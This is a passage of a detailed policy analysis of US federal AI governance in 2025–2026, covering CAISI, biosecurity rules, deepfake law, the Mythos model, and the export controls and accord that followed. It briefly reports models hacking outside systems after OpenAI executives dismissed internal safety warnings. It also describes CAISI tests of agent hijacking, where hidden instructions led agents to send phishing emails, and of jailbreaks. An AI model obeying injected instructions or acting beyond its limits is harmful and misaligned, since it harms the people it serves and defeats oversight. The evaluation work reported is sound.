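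Fear of China explains part of this record. Trump never approved Blackwell sales to China, and the November rule lost American companies customers. But it does not explain the H200 sale. Officials who believed that a reporting requirement could lose America the race should have strongly opposed selling China a million advanced chips, yet several of them approved it. Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's wish for a trade truce are better explanations. The sale was consistent with the views of e/acc's founders, who disliked chip controls, but Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and would have had reason to seek it without e/acc.

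### Whether talk of a race drives policy or justifies it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance began as a fiction. He says, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that almost all the people promoting the strong version of this story are in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from it through investment or looser rules. He thinks the real race to build artificial general intelligence is between American companies.

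Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether deregulation would help to win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects three claims behind it. He says deregulation would not bring a lasting lead, because rivals now catch up within months. Nor would it speed up innovation, because clear rules can reduce uncertainty and help companies invest. It would also make a country less secure, because dropping safeguards makes it easier for enemies to misuse AI against it. He thinks the belief persists because it appeals to companies that like freedom and to politicians who like simple stories.

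His first point could also support the opposite conclusion, because a two-month delay caused by regulation matters more if the lead is only a few months. Much of the research behind his second point concerns environmental rules, whose effects on car factories may not be a good guide to how regulation would affect AI laboratories. His third point is the most persuasive, because a stolen or misused American model does harm whichever country is ahead.

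Neither author can show what officials privately believe, but behaviour offers some evidence. The AI Now Institute points out that Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a modest safety provision. That change coincided with a bill in California, not with any news from China. In April 2025 Hausenloy predicted that accelerationists would talk like China hawks and carry on as before. Nvidia, at least, fits that prediction well, since it fought the export controls that hawks cared about most.

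Other people who talked about a race had less to gain. Sullivan did not profit from the chip controls, which hurt one of America's most valuable companies. Many investors probably believed in the race sincerely, even though the belief was also convenient for them. Even if the race began as a fiction, it may become real. *The three main doctrines* notes that the Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

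Rendall and colleagues make a narrower claim that these objections do not refute. They accept that China is competing but say it does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", so an American sprint might provoke China into racing too. They add that America could lose such a race, that fear of falling behind could start a war, and that either side might lose control of what it built.

Talk of a race with China probably drove the chip controls of 2022, which imposed costs on American companies. It probably served mostly to justify the repeal of Biden's AI order, which Republicans had already promised for other reasons.

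### China's own AI rules

China began regulating its AI companies before the United States did, although the third step of the race argument assumes that it will not regulate them. Since August 2023, national rules have required content from chatbots and similar services offered to the Chinese public to reflect "core socialist values". Companies whose products could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China already had more AI regulation than the United States when DeepSeek built R1. Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label material made with AI.

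American executives acknowledged that China regulates AI when it helped their argument. In the hearings of 2023 and 2024, Rijul Gupta, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to AI. Two years later, opponents of American AI rules were describing China as a country without such rules.

Accelerationists can reasonably reply that most Chinese rules control what chatbots may say to the public and do not apply to research or to models a company uses only internally. Censoring chatbots may do little to slow the development of more powerful ones. China can also relax rules that get in the way, as it did in 2023 when it softened the first draft of its chatbot rules. So China's example does not prove that a country can regulate AI safety without slowing development. But Biden's reporting requirement was also light, and it required less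 of companies than China does before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

Trump has begun to find out whether China would accept limits on more dangerous uses of AI. In September 2026, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where they were friendly but left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has announced a way to check that the other is complying.

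## Safety measures kept or added in 2025

Trump's officials kept several of Biden's safety measures and added a few of their own, even while arguing that safety rules would help China win. Almost none of these measures set rules for how AI companies build or release models.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's Commerce Department launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to ANSI (2024), a standards organisation. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company before the end of the year.

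By late February 2025, the institute looked "effectively done for" to Fortune (2025). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left on February 5, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that planned dismissals at NIST would gut the institute. It is unclear how many people the institute lost, but it kept some of its best-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

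On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never set mandatory standards for companies.

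Most of CAISI's new mandate continues the institute's earlier work of making voluntary agreements with developers, testing their models and writing guidelines. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also told it to look for backdoors in foreign models, compare American AI with its rivals, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The mandate does not mention bias or the possibility of people losing control of an American model.

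Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute continuing its "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. The testing itself was closer to the continuation MacKenzie saw, but Carvao's account better describes its purpose. Even the international network of safety institutes, which the United States first convened in San Francisco in 2024, later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation, and science".

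The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after the change. Commerce later renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### What CAISI found in 2025

In 2025, CAISI again worked with the British institute to look for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies made concrete improvements as a result, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST left the details to the companies' blog posts, including OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

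CAISI was much more open about Chinese models. On September 30 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes two results about safety:

- **Hijacking.** Testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow them, for instance by sending phishing emails.
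- **Jailbreaking.** Testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

Both results would be useful to a company choosing a model, but Lutnick presented the study mainly as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was awkward for officials who had justified deregulation by saying that China was close behind. In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*).

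CAISI can't compel a company to submit a model or fix a flaw, and it is small. Its 2026 budget was about $11 million, according to a NIST presentation (2026), and the White House asked Congress to raise that to $28 million for 2027. Britain's institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Safety research in the AI Action Plan

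The AI Action Plan of July 2025 states a concern that AI safety researchers share, that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The plan (full text in the AGORA database) recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within the limits people set for it) and robustness against attempts to trick it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would run the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

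The plan recommends this research because the armed forces can use AI more if they can rely on it, which is much like the reason Biden's officials gave for testing. The plan never mentions a model escaping human control, but the research would be useful against that danger too. LawAI thought all three of the plan's recommendations on the subject were likely to make frontier models more secure.

The plan also called for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted, Biden's national security memorandum had contained a similar provision. Other recommendations were for CAISI to hold at least two meetings a year on how to test AI, and for agencies to prepare for AI system failures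 as they already do for cyberattacks.

None of these measures binds developers or came with a deadline. CAISI's testing is the best evidence that anyone acted on them, though some of it had started before the plan. It is unclear whether DARPA began a new programme because of the plan.

### Synthetic DNA and dangerous biological research

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who is buying. Screening matters more as AI improves, because someone who has learned from a chatbot how to make a virus may still need to buy the DNA.

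In April 2024 OSTP, the White House science office, published a framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, which Biden's AI order had required (OSTP 2024). It made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Parts of it were due to take effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

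On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The AI Action Plan then called for screening to be enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation", under which suppliers vouched for themselves.

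The new DNA screening policy came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as considerably stricter than Biden's. Anyone using federal life sciences money must buy from certified suppliers, who have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has checked. They must also keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block jobs that an approved screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

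The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, about two and a half years after Biden's first requirements were due. It also leaves out private laboratories that take no federal money, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Congress could close that gap, and in June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others signed a letter asking it to make screening mandatory. The legal scholar Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the survival of screening policy under both presidents partly to the national security case for it and partly to industry support.

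The rest of Trump's order dealt with "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. Biden's officials had written a policy on such research that was to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, Trump gave the science office 120 days to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came in July 2026, about ten months late. It ends federal funding for this research in the United States and for some research abroad.

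AI was a minor concern in both the order and the policy. Many Republicans believed that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which explains the order better than concern about AI does. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy sets up a group of officials to monitor developments in AI and biology. But it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. In 2025, NTI praised the original order's plan for stricter DNA screening but warned that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

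### Rules for "high-impact" AI

The budget office's April 2025 memo on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, contains the most detailed safety rules of Trump's first year back in office. They apply when an AI system's output is a main basis for a government decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. This could include a system that helps decide whether a veteran gets a benefit or one that controls equipment at a dam.

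Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects, including those on privacy and civil rights. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal to a person where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

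Each agency largely supervises itself. Biden's version of the requirements had taken effect in December 2024, but Trump's memo set a new deadline of April 3, 2026. It is unclear how many agencies were ready by then.

Trump's version is also weaker. The new memo dropped Biden's requirements that agencies check whether a system treated groups of people unfairly, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human decision-maker instead. The budget office could not easily have dropped the whole subject, because a law Trump signed in December 2020 requires it to advise agencies on using AI, including how to reduce discrimination.

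### The Take It Down Act

Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, whether the images are genuine or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps where users post material must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

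The Take It Down Act is the only measure described here that Congress passed, so the next president cannot revoke it. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it in the Senate, which passed it without opposition, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Its criminal penalties for publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, applied at once. Platforms had a year to set up a way for people to request the removal of such images, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

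The Take It Down Act required platforms to moderate content, although the administration had called content moderation censorship. Digital rights groups warned that people would use false complaints to get lawful material taken down, since platforms in a hurry usually delete material before checking the complaint. Trump gave them some reason to worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

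The act punishes people who post the images and platforms that leave them up. Unlike Minnesota's later law, it does not punish a company merely for offering software that makes them.

### How the measures compare with Biden's

| Subject | Biden's order and the memos it led to | Trump's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test results of very large models | Developers must report them | No duty to report | Dropped |
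| Government tests of frontier models | Voluntary, by the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, by CAISI | Kept |
| Agencies' own high-stakes AI | Testing, monitoring, appeals, checks for unfair treatment | Testing, monitoring, appeals | Weakened |
| Discrimination by AI in the wider economy | Agencies must use existing law against it | No such instruction | Dropped |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Risk assessments every year | Proposed centre for sharing information on threats | Weakened |
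| Synthetic DNA | Screening as a condition of research money | Same condition, with outside checks and penalties | Kept, and strengthened in 2026 |
| Interpretability and control | No dedicated programme | Proposed DARPA programme | New |
| Sexual deepfakes | Guidance on labelling and detecting AI images | Criminal penalties and a removal deadline | New |

Most of the measures that survived concern national security, and few concern bias or loss of control. The high-impact rules are an exception, since they protect people from bad decisions about benefits or policing, but Congress had already required guidance on that. Research on control is only a partial exception, because Trump's officials supported it for military reasons.

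Protecting children explains only part of the list. The Take It Down Act also protects adults, and the child safety exemptions in Trump's preemption order only left state laws alone. The clearest federal step for children came in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other companies to explain how they protect young users of companion chatbots.

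National security doesn't easily explain why Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement, which was aimed partly at weapons and cyberattacks. Unlike the measures that were kept, it applied to AI developers. The binding rules that remained or were added in 2025 applied to government agencies, researchers with federal grants, and people or websites that publish sexual images. This pattern mostly fits Andreessen Horowitz's request to punish misuse and leave development alone. But the deepfake bill dates from 2024 and the DNA rules from Biden's order, so the firm can't take credit for either.

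### Who argued for them inside the administration

Different people in the administration supported different measures. Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and the Action Plan credits her with championing it. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, defended the new limits on biological research in The Wall Street Journal, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan, already favoured more openness from AI companies. It is unclear who in the budget office argued for keeping the high-impact rules.

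CAISI had the widest support. Lutnick kept it when he could have closed it, and Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that he favoured giving it more resources, FedScoop reported. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, recommended that Congress write CAISI into law to protect it from "political turnover". Jay Obernolte, who had backed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, thought CAISI needed close to $100 million a year, about nine times what it had.

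## Government review of the most capable models in 2026

At the start of 2026, the federal government's main check on new frontier models was CAISI's voluntary testing. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request.

### Mythos

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April. The company said Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix is ready when an attacker uses it. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic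 therefore kept Mythos from the public and shared it with the government and a small group of companies whose software runs much of the internet and other critical systems. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable.

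Most earlier warnings to officials about AI catastrophe were about future systems. Mythos was a present danger to banks, and an official could take it seriously without believing that AI might escape human control. That is probably why it persuaded people whom AI safety advocates had failed to convince.

The White House began intervening before it had a written policy. It reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not look as closely at OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model.

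### The proposal to approve models like medicines

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order on testing. Companies would release powerful models after showing that the models were safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Hassett was seriously suggesting something similar to the drug-style trials for algorithms that Bayeslord had joked about in 2023.

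Bessent also said the government had a duty to keep people safe. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". According to the Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026), this meant that an approval system was unlikely.

Officials disagreed about more than Hassett's proposal. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes three camps among senior staff. The table also includes Hassett and a group of Trump's supporters outside the government.

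| Who | What they wanted | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | As little review as possible | Slower releases would help China, and voluntary review could become mandatory |
| Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent | Voluntary early access for the government | Misuse of new models by criminals and other attackers |
| Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Tighter limits on models like Mythos | China might get them |
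| Kevin Hassett | A safety process before release, like the one for medicines | Models that expose security flaws |
| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Government testing and approval | Distrust of Silicon Valley and AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported a voluntary system. It would have placed little burden on Anthropic, which was already holding Mythos back. Anthropic had also increased its lobbying spending from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

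Meanwhile, agencies were competing to test the models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and on May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within days it had deleted the details from its website. The intelligence agencies also wanted to test the models, and they had access to classified information about cyberattacks, which CAISI's experts did not always have.

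### The cancelled signing

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had been discussing an order with the leading AI companies since late April. His office asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements and did not send the draft to other agencies for the usual review.

On May 20 the White House invited the companies' leaders to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already on planes. Sacks had attended briefings that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose the order. On the morning of the planned signing he phoned Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to an official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to the president, although Musk denied that he had stopped the order.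 Semafor reported that some of the staff who sided with them worked at Hassett's own council.

Sacks feared that companies would come to treat the voluntary review as a licence they had to obtain, and that a future president could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

The draft was milder than these objections suggest. Companies could ignore it, and one clause already ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, concluded that its opponents objected to the government having any settled role. They conceded that a review of up to 90 days was a serious burden. Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst at the free-market Abundance Institute, had pointed out that companies had once released six models in three months. But the professors warned that without an orderly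 process, the government would eventually panic in response to some threat and go too far.

Trump signed the order on June 2. Senior aides had persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a WIRED article reposted by the University of Georgia. The maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

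Sacks now defended the order. He called the shorter period a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases, and said the order was meant only for large jumps in cyber capability. But the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the AI Action Plan, calling the order "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing" because Trump had signed almost the same text he had rejected twelve days earlier.

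### How the voluntary framework works

Most of White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, concerns the government's own cyber defences. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share software flaws and coordinate repairs. The part on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to design a system that works as follows:

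1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
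5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The public may have to wait longer than 30 days for a model, because the 30 days come before the developer shares it with trusted partners. Chilson also noted that neither the NSA's decision on whether a model qualifies nor officials' views on partners are subject to a deadline.

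The classified test covers only cyberattacks, and leaves out biological weapons and loss of human control. Starting with cyberattacks makes practical sense because, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out, whether a model can find and exploit a flaw is fairly objective and much less disputed than whether it could help someone build a bioweapon. But the same article objects that a voluntary system can't restrain a reckless developer, who can stay out of it.

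Biden's order had required developers to report their own test results above a public threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the model itself and keeps the threshold secret. Ball thought the secrecy was wrong because most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance and could not know whether the order covered the models they were training. He suspected that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10²⁶.

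Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare in October, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies can share covered models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

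Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, preferred that CAISI run the tests. He warned that people in Europe and elsewhere might lose trust in American models if a spy agency examined them first. That would hurt the foreign sales that Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to promote.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. On June 12 Lutnick ordered the company not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use them without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's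 nationality.

Lutnick's reasons are only partly known. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), relying on Reuters, reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. But Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but it considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models.

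He acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows Commerce to inform a company privately that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it applied to every foreigner in the world.

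The order also stretched the meaning of an export. Export law mainly governs the transfer of technology, but Fable's users receive only its answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had expanded the law to cover the mere use of a model.

Four House members, two from each party, raised further problems in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One was Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium on state AI laws. They understood that Lutnick had used a rule about military intelligence, and asked what evidence he had of military intelligence use. They pointed out that if he was also relying on his power to control emerging technologies, the law requires consultation with other agencies and public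 notice first. They also asked whether any unrestricted models had the same abilities.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He may be right if the rule on military intelligence was enough by itself. But the department then had to treat every foreign user as a plausible route to a foreign spy agency, which is hard to defend for a foreign engineer at Anthropic's own offices. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

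Commerce lifted its restrictions in stages. In late June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and included both their foreign staff and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored them the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the dispute as an 18-day standoff.

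Some observers suspected revenge because Hegseth's department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed doubt that the models had seriously frightened anyone in the government. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

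OpenAI's next release weakened the revenge theory. On June 26 the company said that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

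The administration was on far better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic, so a grudge cannot explain its request to OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request as a sign that the government had a new policy for the whole industry. A grudge may still explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

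Later that month, CNBC reported that the government was deciding which companies could have early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had welcomed the June order as an important step, but by July he was calling Washington's policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to a Fortune headline. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry missed Biden's approach.

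### Two readings of the new policy

CSIS analysts Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams concluded that accelerationists "still rule the roost". They pointed out that the June order was voluntary, that technology executives had delayed and softened it, and that most large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. They did not expect the order to change much in practice.

Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress took nearly the opposite view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the government now decided what standards the most powerful models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. He thought these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. He also worried that a president could abuse the system by secretly letting one political party use a new model before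 an election and denying it to the other. He wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Mehta and Williams wrote before the export controls. They described the order's text accurately, but Lutnick then showed that the government could act without it. Conner also wrote the Lawfare article, so the two pieces are not independent support for his view. But by late June, others who disagree with him about much else had reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), for example, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

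That complaint also shows where "licensing" is inaccurate. A licensing system normally has published requirements, an office that applies them and a way to appeal. In June 2026 companies faced something closer to official pressure backed by a threat. A contributor to Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a legal basis. That gave OpenAI a good case for refusing the government's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. A company that expects to win in court may still not want to lose a month of sales first.

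Conner's reading is closer to what happened in June and early July. The months since are harder to judge. Anthropic released the successors to both restricted models on November 9, but it is unclear whether or how the government's review affected the release.

The episode is also the clearest failure of the accelerationists' influence. Sacks had shortened the review, but he could not stop a cabinet secretary who already had the legal power to act. By successfully resisting formal rules, he may even have made the intervention cruder. According to Just Security's article on the export controls, without broader safety regulation, Commerce might have no tool except private orders to individual companies. The result was close to what e/acc's founders had feared, but the officials responsible were mostly worried about hackers and China, and few had adopted the wider concerns of AI safety.

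### The September call for a slowdown

The debate widened in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in alarm. On September 12, Dario Amodei published his proposal that the industry slow down. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so he also asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let AI companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. On September 18, according to AP, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

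The June framework could not provide what Amodei was asking for. A 30-day test can show whether a finished model is good at hacking, but it does not slow the development of the next one. The test is also tied to release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without any review.

On September 14, Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". But he did not repeal the June order, and two weeks later he invited the companies' leaders to lunch.

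### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Only the audits are done by outsiders, and each company chooses its own auditors. The government has no role in any of the four layers and can't punish a company that breaks its promise.

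The accord does not call for a slowdown. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled. The text is consistent with both views because it mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor might have caught such a problem, but the accord would not have required anyone to tell the government about it.

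### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an AP report, lists three other members: Emil Michael, who had wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who runs the federal personnel office.

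The task force therefore includes both security officials and a former colleague of Andreessen's, and it is unclear which side will have more influence. Trump told it to keep America ahead, protect the public, and consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. Its 120-day deadline falls around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

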